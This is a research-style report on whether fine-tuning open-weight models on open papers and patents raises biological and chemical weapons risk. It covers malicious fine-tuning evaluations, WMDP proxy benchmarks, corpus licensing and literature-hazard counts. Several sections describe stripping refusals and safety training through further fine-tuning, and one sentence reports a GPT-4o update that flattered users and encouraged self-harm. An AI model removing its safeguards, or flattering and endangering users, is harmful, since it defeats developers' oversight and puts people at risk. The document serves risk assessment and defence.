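# Open scientific papers and patents as fine-tuning data for testing biological and chemical risk in open-weight models

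## Why fine-tune an open-weight model on published science?

To find out whether an AI model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, evaluators sometimes train it further on scientific literature before testing it. They have the most reason to do this with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. Published biology and chemistry are an obvious choice of training data for someone modifying such a model, so evaluators try this before others do to learn how much more capable the model becomes.

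### Open weights

CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a model's weights as billions of numerical parameters, adjusted during training, that represent what the model learned. The company behind a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights. Users send text and get text back, and the company can filter requests, watch for misuse and ban accounts. With an open-weight model, users can run the weights on private hardware, where the developer can't see what they do with the model.

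Open weights let outside researchers examine a model's inner workings and let organisations run it without depending on a supplier. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a July letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed models in capability. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biosecurity researcher Steph Guerra reports that the open-weight models her team tested had capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models.

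Developers cannot recall an open-weight model once they have released it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI releases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the update flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. Even if a developer stops distributing an open-weight model, existing copies keep working and their owners can continue to share them.

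Users can also remove or bypass an open-weight model's safeguards. Someone who runs the model at home can leave out the filters that screen its inputs and outputs. The developer may also have trained the model to refuse certain requests, but further training can undo this. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* update cites research in which fewer than 100 training examples reversed techniques meant to resist such tampering, and Guerra calls removing the safeguards "pretty trivial and low-cost". *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points to a study in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it to their own purposes.

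### Testing the version that an attacker would build

Developers of open-weight models have usually estimated possible harm by asking the released model dangerous questions and counting how often it refuses. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) identify a key flaw in this method, which is that it tests the released version when a determined attacker would use a different one. On one of their tests of written biology answers, the released gpt-oss scored zero only because it refused, so the score doesn't measure what the model knows.

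A worst-case assessment tries to fix this by estimating what a model could do after a capable attacker has modified it. The usual method is malicious fine-tuning, in which the evaluator trains the model to be as capable as possible in a harmful field, then tests it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats such tests as a necessary step before an open release, on the grounds that a developer is in effect releasing a range of possible variants, and standard tests give only a lower bound on how dangerous the worst one could be. However, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning attacks before release.

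Despite agreement on the principle, there is no agreed method. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also makes malicious fine-tuning part of any worst-case assessment, but says it "remains unclear" how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously. This is difficult partly because each test is only one attempt. If fine-tuning fails to make a model more dangerous, the evaluator has learned only that this data, used in this way, did not help, and a better-prepared attacker might still succeed.

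Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which the contents of the fine-tuning data strongly affected how well an attack worked. They also note that even a fairly long fine-tuning run may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so computing power will not stop many people. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suspect that the difficulty of getting good data might. A harmless research dataset and its accompanying tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they expect a truly hazardous equivalent to be even harder to assemble. The later paper by Casper and colleagues, which shares several authors with *Deep Ignorance*, leaves open whether data is a significant barrier.

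Published science bears on that disagreement because it already exists and much of it is free to read. If ordinary papers were nearly as useful to an attacker as data that experts had prepared for the purpose, the supposed bottleneck would mostly disappear.

### Three kinds of training

A language model learns by predicting text. It takes in a passage one token at a time (a token is about three quarters of an English word) and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then compares those probabilities with the token that did come next and computes the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted:

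loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | all the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens in the passage. The loss on a token is about 0.7 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it a probability of one in a hundred. The program adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, then goes on to the next passage. Pretraining, the first and by far the longest round of training, repeats this over trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on a chosen and much smaller set of data.

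*Training on documents* continues pretraining with papers as the text, without giving the model questions to answer. The model gets better at predicting the text of such papers, and it learns facts because they help with prediction. Each token has the same weight, so a sentence of acknowledgements counts as much in training as an equally long sentence of results.

*Training on questions and answers* requires someone to write or collect the questions first. In the simple form, the loss is computed only on an example answer, and the model learns to produce similar answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Both methods train the model to use what it has learned, which training on plain text alone does not do. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss relied mainly on reinforcement learning and gave the model access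 to a web browser.

*Training a model to stop refusing* rewards it for complying with requests it would otherwise decline. This needs no new biology. Wallace and colleagues distinguish it from what they call domain-specific capability training. They reduced refusals to nearly zero without harming the model's general abilities.

A model may score higher on a biology test after fine-tuning for several reasons, which are easy to confuse. The training may have added biological knowledge, adapted the model to the style of the questions, or just stopped it from refusing. Only the first is evidence about the value of the literature.

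There is also reason to doubt that fine-tuning on papers teaches a model much. Casper and colleagues point out that models seem to acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities and tends to add a thin "wrapper" over them. If so, fine-tuning on papers might mostly bring back what the model had already learned from the same papers in pretraining. Distinguishing this recovered knowledge from new learning requires a model that never saw the papers in pretraining, which the *Deep Ignorance* experiments provide.

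### Four kinds of source

An evaluator building a corpus (a collection of training text) from the open scientific record will find four main kinds of document.

| Source | Who writes it | For whom | What checking it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-access paper | Researchers, about their own experiments | Other researchers in the field, though anyone may read it free of charge | Outside specialists judge the methods and conclusions before publication; they seldom repeat the experiments |
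| Preprint | The same researchers, usually before a journal has accepted the work | The same readers, often months earlier | The server's screeners look for unsuitable or plainly problematic submissions; no specialist has to review the science |
| Review article | Specialists, about other people's papers | Newcomers and researchers from neighbouring fields | Usually the same specialist review as a paper, though the article itself reports few or no new experiments |
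| Patent | Inventors, normally with a patent attorney | The patent examiner, and later competitors and courts | The examiner judges whether the invention is new, not obvious, and described well enough for a skilled person to carry out; the examiner does not try it |

All four assume a trained reader. A peer reviewer checks whether the conclusions follow from the data, and a patent examiner checks whether a person "skilled in the art" could make the invention work. Neither has to check whether a beginner could follow the text, which is often what an assessor of weapons risk most wants to know.

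The same work may appear as a preprint, a paper, a paragraph in several reviews, and a patent application, so a count of documents overstates how many separate findings a corpus holds. Unless the evaluator intervenes, the training program also gives a preprint that later proved wrong the same weight as the paper that corrected it.

### Why researchers test proxies

An evaluator needs a test to find out whether fine-tuning made a model more dangerous. A direct test would check whether the model can provide the information needed to make a weapon, but the answer key would itself be hazardous. Partly for this reason, developers keep their own tests of this kind private, so outsiders cannot repeat them.

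*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by testing proxy knowledge. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Its questions cover knowledge that is a "precursor, neighbor, or component" of hazardous knowledge, meaning that a person would have to learn it first, that it is on a closely related subject, or that it is one part of the hazardous knowledge. A model that lacks this proxy knowledge probably lacks the hazardous knowledge too.

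WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the WMDP benchmark, is a set of four-way multiple-choice questions on subjects ranging from the history of weapons programmes to laboratory virology. One copy of the paper gives 4,157 questions across biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, 1,520 of them in biology, while the published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* gives 3,668 in all. Questions that specialists flagged as sensitive were dropped. Two other experts then checked each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers reviewed the whole benchmark against US export controls.

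Li and colleagues tested whether scores on their public questions are a good proxy for more sensitive knowledge. They had removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and they gave these privately to two models. Both models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after being trained to lose their knowledge of the field. Two models and 122 multiple-choice questions are weak evidence, but they suggest that a model that gains or loses the public knowledge also gains or loses the sensitive knowledge.

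Low scores are more informative than high ones. The authors argue that a model that does badly probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but one that does well isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to put the facts together into a sequence of steps. Guerra adds that getting information out of a model is "one small step" on a long pathway that also includes obtaining materials and doing laboratory work. Li and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that automation and outsourcing may reduce the practical barriers, and that some kinds of knowledge help people overcome them.

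The questions came with a collection of papers from PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical literature. O'Brien and colleagues count 24,453 papers on proxy subjects (the WMDP paper set) and another 66,360 on general biology for comparison. Li and colleagues assembled them to make models forget the material in the first group while retaining the second. Researchers still use the papers that way, as in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026). But the first group works equally well for teaching a model the same material, so the WMDP paper set has become the standard substitute for the papers an attacker would choose for fine-tuning.

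The set has three limitations. It includes the papers that the question writers drew on for WMDP-Bio, so a model trained on it has already seen the test's source material. Its documents are all scientific papers, so results from it don't directly show the effect of training on patents. It also has no chemical counterpart, so evidence from fine-tuning on it covers only biology. Li and colleagues wrote chemistry questions but built no chemistry corpus, because they doubted that making models forget chemistry would be worth the damage to the models' general abilities.

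### What an assessor needs to know about a corpus

An assessor has to establish three things about any such collection of papers or patents. The first is how much of it bears on weapons and which necessary knowledge is missing. The second is whether an attacker could get the full text in bulk, in a form that a training program can read, and at what cost. The third is what the model can do after training on it that it could not do before.

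A corpus can be strong on one of these and weak on another. A highly relevant collection may be out of an attacker's reach if it is behind a paywall. One that anybody can download may already have been in the model's pretraining data, in which case fine-tuning on it may add very little. Li and colleagues think the pretraining data probably included many of the open-access papers their questions are based on.

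## How freely can the papers and patents be obtained?

Anyone can read millions of biology papers and patents online for free. Archives and copyright holders allow bulk copying of fewer of them, and fewer still have a licence that clearly covers training an AI model. These limits matter to an evaluator who has to follow the rules, but hardly at all to an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that an attacker's main difficulty is choosing the right papers, which is plausible but supported by little evidence.

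### The size of the open record

The US National Library of Medicine runs PubMed Central, the main free archive of full papers in biology and medicine. PubMed, the index mentioned earlier, lists papers and gives their abstracts, while PubMed Central stores the papers themselves. The archive reached five million articles in July 2018, according to infoDOCKET's *Now Home to More than 5 Million Articles* (2018), and held 11.8 million in 2026. About 3,000 journals deposit every issue in full, and another 250 or so deposit all their articles funded by the US National Institutes of Health.

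Part of this growth is due to funders, many of which now require free access to the research they fund. The UK's Academy of Medical Sciences, for example, requires grant holders to make their peer-reviewed research available through Europe PMC, a related archive at the European Bioinformatics Institute.

Europe PMC also allows a rough estimate of how much biomedical research is free to read, because it lists abstracts whether or not it has the full paper. Invest in Open Infrastructure's *Europe PMC* gives more than 48 million abstracts and 12 million full texts, or about one full text for every four abstracts. Slightly older figures in EMBL-EBI's *What is Europe PMC* give 23%. The share is probably higher for recent papers, because many of the abstracts date from long before open access was common. The estimate also misses any papers that are free on their publishers' websites but not in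 the archive.

This estimate doesn't cover chemistry as a whole. Both archives serve the life sciences and include chemistry mainly when it relates to biology or medicine, so the field overall may be either more open or less open than the estimate suggests.

Preprints add much less text. infoDOCKET's *openRxiv launch to sustain and expand preprint sharing* (2025) reports that the biology and medicine servers, bioRxiv and medRxiv, had hosted more than 325,000 preprints by March 2025. That is under 3% of the number of articles in PubMed Central, and many of the same studies will have appeared in journals since. Sever estimates in *The Story behind the Science* (2026) that only about 12% of biologists post preprints.

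Sever, who co-founded both servers, has described how they screen submissions. They accept only research papers, so anyone building a corpus has to get review articles elsewhere. They also decline papers judged "better after peer review". Sever told a US biosecurity advisory board that this group would include work on creating potential pandemic pathogens. During the COVID-19 pandemic, outside experts agreed to advise the servers on doubtful cases, and few problems arose. Declined papers can still appear in journals, so the screening probably delays some sensitive work without keeping it out of the open record.

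Inventors get exclusive rights for a time in return for publishing their inventions, and patent offices make the documents free to read, apart from those that governments keep secret. The Academy of Medical Sciences' *Academy joins open access repository Europe PMC* mentions over 4 million biological patent records in Europe PMC. That number is out of date, since the archive then held only a third as many full papers as it does now. One invention may also have several records if the inventor seeks protection in several countries. Still, the count puts biological patents in the millions, and it leaves out most of chemistry.

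### Reading, copying and training

The Budapest Open Access Initiative, an early statement of the open access movement's aims, defined open access as the freedom to read, copy and distribute articles and use them "for any other lawful purpose" (quoted in Ong, 2025, *Open?*). In practice, someone who can read an article for free may not be allowed to download thousands like it automatically or train a model on them.

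Anyone can read PubMed Central's articles one at a time, but the archive prohibits automated bulk downloading except through its own services. Its *PMC Open Access Subset* page also states that not all of the articles are available for text mining (analysis by computer) or other reuse.

PubMed Central's *PMC Article Datasets* describes the collections that those services provide. The largest, the Open Access Subset, has millions of articles and preprints, mostly under Creative Commons licences, standard permissions a copyright holder can attach to a work. Another has hundreds of thousands of manuscripts that authors deposited under their funders' policies, and its default terms allow text mining. Together, these collections cover more than half of the archive, according to an official description that the data-sharing site DagsHub reposted. If that is still true, people can lawfully copy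 about 6 million articles in bulk. The Open Access Subset had only just passed 2 million in May 2018, according to infoDOCKET.

Evaluators face few technical obstacles with this part of the literature. The archive supplies the articles in plain text and in a structured, machine-readable format. It also labels retractions and corrections, so evaluators can exclude retracted articles.

It is less clear whether the licences allow training. PubMed Central groups its open articles by whether the licence permits commercial use, not by whether it permits training. Ong argues that a "no derivatives" clause, which forbids sharing adapted versions of a work, generally rules out training a model without separate permission, though US fair-use law might cover some research. PubMed Central's commercial-use group includes articles under one of the no-derivatives licences, so on Ong's reading a company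 would generally need permission to train on those articles. Other articles in the subset have a custom licence or no tagged licence, and someone would have to check those individually.

Publishers have added their own restrictions. In 2024 and 2025, Wiley and Elsevier put notices on their websites reserving all rights over text mining and AI training. Ong says these notices apply even to articles under CC BY, a licence that allows any reuse if the user credits the author. The *New England Journal of Medicine* requires people to get explicit permission for AI training, even if they already have lawful access. MIT Press prints a "no AI training" clause in its open-access books.

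Ong thinks such notices have little legal force against people who rely on an open licence or on fair use, because Creative Commons licences forbid the licensor to add further restrictions. Ong's employer, the Authors Alliance, favours wide access, and publishers presumably see the law differently. But even an unenforceable notice can still put off a cautious institution, because if its lawyers are unsure, the simplest course is to leave the articles out.

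The public can also read preprints, but may not be free to reuse them if the author chose a restrictive licence. Creative Commons, which writes open licences, reports that bioRxiv and medRxiv have updated the forms authors use to choose a licence and added explanations of the open options.

### Whom the limits bind

Users have to work out for themselves what copyright allows. In *Licensing for text and data mining (TDM)*, a post on Europe PMC's developer forum, Stühmer (2026) asked which of the archive's bulk downloads were licensed for text mining and whether software could check each article automatically. The reply was that all the downloads were free to mine, but that users remained responsible for complying with copyright. PubMed Central similarly makes its users "directly and solely responsible" for copyright compliance.

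That warning matters to companies, universities and government institutes, because rights holders can sue them and they have reputations to protect. They may also want to publish their methods, which means saying what they trained on. Evaluators at these organisations will probably use only articles with clear licences, or pay for access to more.

Someone planning a biological or chemical attack has little reason to fear a copyright claim, and a publisher is unlikely to learn of training done on a private machine. The attacker may not need bulk access either, since the number of papers in the WMDP set is only about 0.2% of the number of articles in PubMed Central. Paywalls also do little to stop anyone with a university login.

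An evaluator who uses only openly licensed papers is testing with a narrower corpus than an attacker could use, and may therefore underestimate what fine-tuning could do in the worst case. How much this matters depends on whether the closed papers contain useful information that the open ones lack, which is hard to tell from availability figures.

### Papers that models have already read

Open licensing also makes a paper more likely to have been in a model's pretraining data. The Common Pile (2025), a public collection of openly licensed text for training language models, includes a section of PubMed text, which Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used for their fine-tuning experiments in *DETER*. Developers who draw on the wider web have probably collected many of the same papers. Most current models were therefore probably trained on much of the open biomedical literature, though this is an inference,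 because most developers don't publish a full list of their training data.

The papers with the clearest licences are also the most likely to be in the model's pretraining data, so an evaluator who fine-tunes on them may see little change. Paywalled papers are less likely to be in that data, although other documents in it may include their abstracts and main results.

### Is choosing the papers the hard part?

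If bulk text is this easy to get, O'Brien and colleagues think the difficulty for an attacker may be in selecting it. They say the need for computing power will stop few attackers. Their own attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and they estimate that a few thousand more training steps would cost very little. Adding good data is harder, because someone has to know which papers are worth including.

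Li and colleagues spent $200,000 on WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues infer from this that collecting good fine-tuning data could cost "potentially tens of thousands of dollars" and take significant expert input. The expertise needed for a truly hazardous collection may be much harder to find.

Another reason to take the argument seriously is that telling useful papers from useless ones requires a good understanding of the subject. The beginners whom a model might help most are therefore the least able to choose its training data, while experts could choose well but have less to gain from the model.

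However, the papers cost less than $200,000, because that sum also paid for thousands of test questions across biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. An evaluator needs such questions to measure the effect of fine-tuning, but an attacker can train a model without them. Dividing the whole sum by the number of papers in the WMDP set gives about $8 a paper, so the actual cost per paper must be lower.

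The cost also falls mainly on whoever builds the collection first, because copying an existing set of papers costs almost nothing. Researchers can already get the WMDP paper set by registering and applying for access, so they bear little of the original expense. That level of access is reasonable for proxy material. Tens of thousands of dollars is a lot for one person but would not stop a well-funded group.

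A larger gap in the argument is that nobody yet knows how much the selection improves the result. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship between the effort that goes into a hazardous dataset and the effect of fine-tuning on it "is not well understood", and they leave it to future work.

Glarou and Jaggi provide some indirect evidence that fine-tuning can be effective with a small amount of unselected text. They trained small models from scratch after filtering out the documents with the most medical content, then fine-tuned them on the PubMed section of the Common Pile, without an expert picking out the most useful papers. They measured how much of this text each model needed to predict other PubMed text as well as a model whose pretraining data had not been filtered. Their largest model, with about a billion parameters, needed about 100,000 tokens, or 75,000 words, which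 is roughly the length of one book.

But almost any PubMed paper is relevant to medicine, so there was hardly anything to select. That might be very different for a narrower subject. They also defined their threshold as a loss, and a model can lower its loss on medical papers by learning how they are written, without learning much medicine. A more direct test would fine-tune one copy of a model on papers chosen by experts and another on the same quantity of general biology, then compare their scores. Li and colleagues' two collections of papers would allow a harmless version of this test.

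Even if selection matters, it may be starting to take less of specialists' time. O'Brien and colleagues gave some of the work to language models. One model labelled general text to help train their filter, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, wrote a 1,000-question test from the abstracts of biology papers. Specialists spent time on this sort of question writing when Li and colleagues built WMDP. Today's models are considerably stronger than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

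In both cases, though, experts had already done the difficult part. The abstracts came from the WMDP paper set, and experts had labelled the examples of proxy biology used to train the filter. These results show that a language model can extend a selection made by specialists, but not that it could make a good one for someone who can't check its choices.

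## How much of the literature bears on weapons?

The answer depends mainly on what people count. Published figures range from about 0.02%, the share of manuscripts submitted to one group of microbiology journals that editors sent for extra security review, to more than 9%, the share of documents in an AI training corpus that contain certain technical words. There seems to be no public count of the text that matters most, the text detailed enough to help someone directly with a weapon.

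### What counts as relevant

Most published biology has no particular connection to weapons. A smaller part is the kind of proxy knowledge that WMDP-Bio tests, which vaccine researchers and doctors may use every day. Presumably a much smaller part is directly enabling detail, meaning text someone could follow to carry out a hazardous step. The boundaries are vague, and a single paper may contain some of each.

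US policymakers had the same difficulty. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, describes two categories that the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, proposed in 2007. "Dual-use research" was legitimate work that could yield information for misuse. Nearly all life science fits that description, so the board added "dual-use research of concern" for work whose results someone could misapply directly. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, concluded that the dual-use label still did not clearly identify the research that might need more scrutiny.

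Counts of "gain-of-function" research, in which scientists alter an organism so that it acquires or strengthens some ability, depend heavily on the definition used. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used machine learning and expert review to find about 7,000 PubMed papers from 2000 to mid-2022 on gain or loss of function in pathogens. More of these papers involve loss-of-function work, which weakens a pathogen, than gain-of-function work, and about 24% relate to vaccine development. CSET also stresses that risk varies widely among the gain-of-function studies.

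Signature Science's *Discerning Dangerous Gain of Function* gives a far smaller number. It started with nearly 20,100 PubMed papers that mention "gain of function" in the title or abstract. After several rounds of checking by machines and people, 145 of them, or about 0.7%, appeared dangerous. Most of the others did not involve infectious microbes at all. Counting every paper that uses the phrase would therefore have given a number more than 100 times too high. There may be more than 145 dangerous papers, however, because a paper can describe such work without using the phrase.

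Scientists who disagree about whether research of concern should go ahead seem to agree that there is little of it. A workshop that included people with a range of views found that such research makes up a very small fraction of all biological research (Casadevall, Imperiale and colleagues, 2023, *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern*).

### Counting with a filter

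The largest count comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who wanted to train models without proxy knowledge and so filtered out training documents likely to contain it. They screened about 410 million English web documents, as well as a mix of about 89 million documents for a later stage of training. The later mix had more science in it, along with many examples of questions and instructions.

The broadest filter used only a long list of technical terms, and removed any document with enough matches. In other versions, a classifier (a small model trained to sort documents) then checked the documents this filter had caught and restored some of them. The table shows the share of each collection that each version removed, and the number of documents, calculated from the collection's size.

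| Filter | Web documents | Later, more scientific mix |
|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 8.42% (about 34.5 million) | 9.36% (about 8.3 million) |
| Words, then a classifier that removed even doubtful cases | Not reported | 4.96% (about 4.4 million) |
| Words, then the same classifier on a stricter setting, so that it removed only clearer cases | 0.94% (about 3.9 million) | 2.02% (about 1.8 million) |

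Adding the stricter classifier cut the count for the web documents by almost nine-tenths. Only the standard for removing a document had changed, not the text.

Most of the documents removed from the later mix were scientific papers or web pages. The mix included about 31 million documents from Semantic Scholar, a large index of research papers in all fields. If all 1.8 million documents removed on the stricter setting had been papers, they would make up about 6% of that collection, which gives a rough upper limit for the scientific literature. The share within biology would be higher, since few of the removed papers are likely to be about physics or economics.

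### What the filters caught by mistake

O'Brien and colleagues published a few randomly chosen examples of what they had removed from the later mix. All of them had been through both the word filter and the classifier on its more cautious setting. The examples include a review article on whether infections help to cause Crohn's disease, a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament cancelled after one day because of COVID-19, a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave, and a programmer's question about how to stop competitors from reverse-engineering software.

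Discussion of the pandemic was a common cause of these errors. O'Brien and colleagues also think that most of what they removed from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, was harmless. They acknowledge that their filters "likely have high false-positive rates" and say they chose to remove too much rather than miss something. That is sensible for a safety measure, because losing an article about basketball does little harm. But the results are a poor basis for a count, because every false positive adds to the total.

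Even documents that the filter correctly removed as proxy knowledge can be ordinary medical research. The papers it caught were commonly about biomedicine, public health and virology. One example compares blood cells from healthy people and hepatitis B patients to understand the liver disease that the virus causes.

### Correcting for the mistakes

There is a standard way to adjust a count like this. It needs the filter's precision, which is the share of flagged documents that really belong to the target group, and its recall, which is the share of the target group that the filter flagged. Then:

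estimated share = share flagged × precision ÷ recall

On one of the test sets used by O'Brien and colleagues, the word filter had a precision of 44.02% and a recall of 98.21%. For the web documents this gives:

8.42% × 0.4402 ÷ 0.9821 ≈ 3.8%

Their other test set gave a precision of 58.28% and a recall of 98.02%, which would raise the estimate to about 5.0%.

Neither figure is reliable, because a filter's precision depends on how common relevant documents are in the collection. Suppose a filter catches every relevant document and wrongly flags one harmless document in ten. About 83% of the documents it flags will be relevant if a third of the collection is relevant, but only about 1% will be if one document in a thousand is. In the test set behind the 3.8% estimate, 10,809 of the 30,330 documents (about 36%) contained proxy knowledge, a far higher share than on the web.

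The test figures also don't match the word filter's results on real text. A precision of 44% and a recall of 98% on the test set mean that the filter flagged about 69% of the harmless documents. At the same error rate, it would have removed at least 69% of the web documents, but it removed 8.42%. The harmless test documents must therefore have been much harder to distinguish from proxy material than ordinary web pages are.

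Much of this is due to how the researchers built the test. Many of the harmless documents were papers on general biology, which share a lot of vocabulary with the proxy papers. Another 6,637 were web pages that the word filter had already flagged and a language model had then judged harmless, so every one of them was bound to count as an error. The filter's precision is higher on the other test set almost entirely because that set leaves these pages out.

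The recall figure is uncertain too, though probably less so. Most of the proxy documents in the test were papers from the WMDP set or machine-written lectures, articles and exams based on them, so the filter may have missed a larger share of the proxy knowledge elsewhere on the web. O'Brien and colleagues take the poor WMDP-Bio scores of the models they trained on filtered text as a sign that recall was high enough. They did not measure either figure on the real corpus, because labelling so many documents would have taken a huge amount of work.

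The flagged web pages allow a rougher estimate that is probably closer to the truth. The language model labelled about 75,000 of them and put about 8,500 (11%) in the proxy group. Eleven per cent of the 8.42% flagged is just under 1% of the web documents. This assumes that the labelled pages were a fair sample of the flagged ones and that the model labelled them correctly. Its instructions were to count borderline cases as proxy knowledge, so it may have included too many.

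An estimate of about 1% is also very close to the 0.94% that the classifier removed on its stricter setting. The researchers trained the classifier partly on the same labels, so this agreement is weaker support than an independent match would be. Still, 1% seems a better guess than 3.8% for the proportion of web documents that contain proxy knowledge, provided that "proxy knowledge" includes much of everyday virology.

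### Counts by editors and by language models

Journal editors and research funders have found far less when they looked for work that worried them. Rappert collected several of these counts, all from before large language models existed:

- The American Society for Microbiology's journals sent 3 of 16,000 manuscripts for additional biosecurity review.
- Nature's publisher identified 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008 as having dual-use potential, and rejected none of them for that reason.
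- The Wellcome Trust, a British medical funder, flagged two grant applications between 2009 and early 2014, and turned both down on scientific grounds.

The two journal counts come to about 0.02% and 0.04%. They are low partly because editors applied a much narrower test than a word filter does, and partly because many of them barely checked. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey of 400 life-science journals by David Resnik and colleagues at a US government health institute. Of the 155 that replied, 5.8% had reviewed a dual-use study in the previous five years, and only 7.7% had a written policy for handling one. One editor had reviewed such manuscripts without having heard the term "dual use". Rappert points out that US spending on biodefence research grew by billions of dollars after 2001, which should have produced more dual-use work, yet reviewers still flagged almost nothing.

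A more recent count, *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026), used a language model as the reviewer. It started with the titles and abstracts of 52,713 bioRxiv preprints from 2024 and 2025, and a word screen picked out 2,361 of them, or 4.5%. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then scored the 1,000 most recent of these on 17 criteria, some based on US policy. The model flagged 232 on at least one criterion, and 114 on the criteria for dual-use research of concern. If the rest of the 2,361 were flagged at the same rates, the totals would be about 1% and 0.5% of all the preprints.

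Those percentages are rough. The newest preprints may differ from the others, and no one checked the scores by hand on a large scale. GPT-4.1 also gave different scores when it scored the same abstracts again. By the usual standard, its scores were not consistent enough to support firm conclusions on any of the 17 criteria, and on nine they did not meet the lower standard for tentative conclusions.

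The choice of model made an even larger difference. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-4.1 scored the screened preprints about 1.16 on average, and gpt-oss-120b scored them 0.19. A count based on gpt-oss-120b's scores would presumably have been much lower. The method did at least separate relevant from irrelevant work, since a random sample of preprints that the word screen had not selected scored 0.02 on average.

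This 1% and the 1% from the web documents measure different things, so one doesn't confirm the other. Proxy knowledge should be far more common in biology preprints than on the web in general. If the two shares are the same, Sharma and colleagues probably used a narrower definition, or missed whatever doesn't show in an abstract.

### The detail that nobody has counted

None of these figures is a count of directly enabling detail. The 145 papers in the Signature Science study probably come closest, but the researchers judged whether the work appeared dangerous, not whether a reader could repeat it from the published text. Sharma and colleagues read no full papers, so they did not see the methods sections and supplements where authors usually put practical detail. Some of their criteria were meant to pick up signs of such detail in the abstracts, but GPT-4.1's scores on several of these were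 among its least consistent.

A trustworthy count would also be hard to publish, because other researchers could check it only if they knew which documents it included, and a list of those documents would help an attacker. Governments or AI companies may have made private counts. So the lack of a public figure is not evidence that enabling detail is either rare or common.

Even an accurate percentage might be of limited use, because one sufficiently detailed paper could matter more than a million on related subjects. If an evaluator knew that 0.01% of a corpus directly enabled weapons development, they would still need to know what those documents covered and whether they contained anything an attacker couldn't easily work out or find elsewhere.

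### Chemistry

All these counts are about biology, and there doesn't seem to be a comparable one for chemistry. *Lit2Vec* (2026) gives an idea of how much text such a count would have to cover. It found 18.6 million chemistry records in a large open index of research papers, or about 9.3% of the index, but only 1.07 million came with the full text. *Lit2Vec* built its collection for general use and sorted the papers by subject and licence, but did not rate them for hazard.

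The filtering results can't fill this gap. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier to recognise proxy knowledge in biology and included chemistry texts among the examples of harmless material, so it could have missed a paper bearing on chemical weapons.

*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (Goldman, 2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data by reusing GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. OpenAI must have a count of what it removed, or could easily produce one. But O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who mention such filtering give precise details of what they removed or how much. Anyone who quotes a single percentage for "biological and chemical" literature is therefore applying a figure for biology to both.

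### Do harmless facts become hazardous when someone gathers them?

All of these counts come from judging documents one at a time. Some researchers worry that facts which are harmless separately could be dangerous together. If so, a corpus could be hazardous even if no document in it is, and the percentage of flagged papers would not show this. Traditional review would have missed it too because, as Rappert notes, it concentrated on the risks and benefits of individual experiments.

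Sharma and colleagues make a version of this argument in three steps. Open preprints contain scattered technical detail. Language models can summarise, translate or adapt that detail for people with little expertise. With commercial DNA synthesis and automated laboratories also available, people with minimal training might then attempt experiments that were previously beyond them. The researchers' data bear only on the first step, and they say clearly that they measured how available the information is, not whether anyone could use it.

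O'Brien and colleagues argue in a footnote that a model probably adds little if it finds hazardous information by searching the web, because a person could use the same search tool without the model. Much the same applies to a corpus of public papers, because collecting them creates no new information and anyone could already have read them.

This reply is convincing for people who know what to search for. But using the papers also requires reconciling experiments done under different conditions and noticing what is missing, which a beginner may be unable to do even with every relevant paper. The disagreement is about whether a model can do that work for the beginner, which is hard to settle by arguing about the papers.

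Fine-tuning a model on the papers would not necessarily enable it to combine information from them. A model might learn one fact from each of two papers and never connect them. Current tests do little to show whether a model can make such connections. O'Brien and colleagues based each question in their 1,000-question test on a single paper abstract, and the answer was meant to be obvious to anyone reading that abstract. A model could therefore get full marks without combining two sources.

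Researchers could test the aggregation argument safely with ordinary biology. They would write some questions that require facts from a single paper and others that require facts from several, then compare a model's answers before and after fine-tuning on those papers. If its scores rose only on the single-paper questions, the argument would look weaker, at least for that model and that kind of training.

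O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but, "in an abundance of caution", withheld their dataset of filtered pretraining data, even though they had drawn it from public collections. A ready-made collection would save an attacker the work of selecting the material, so withholding it could make sense even if the facts don't become more dangerous when combined.

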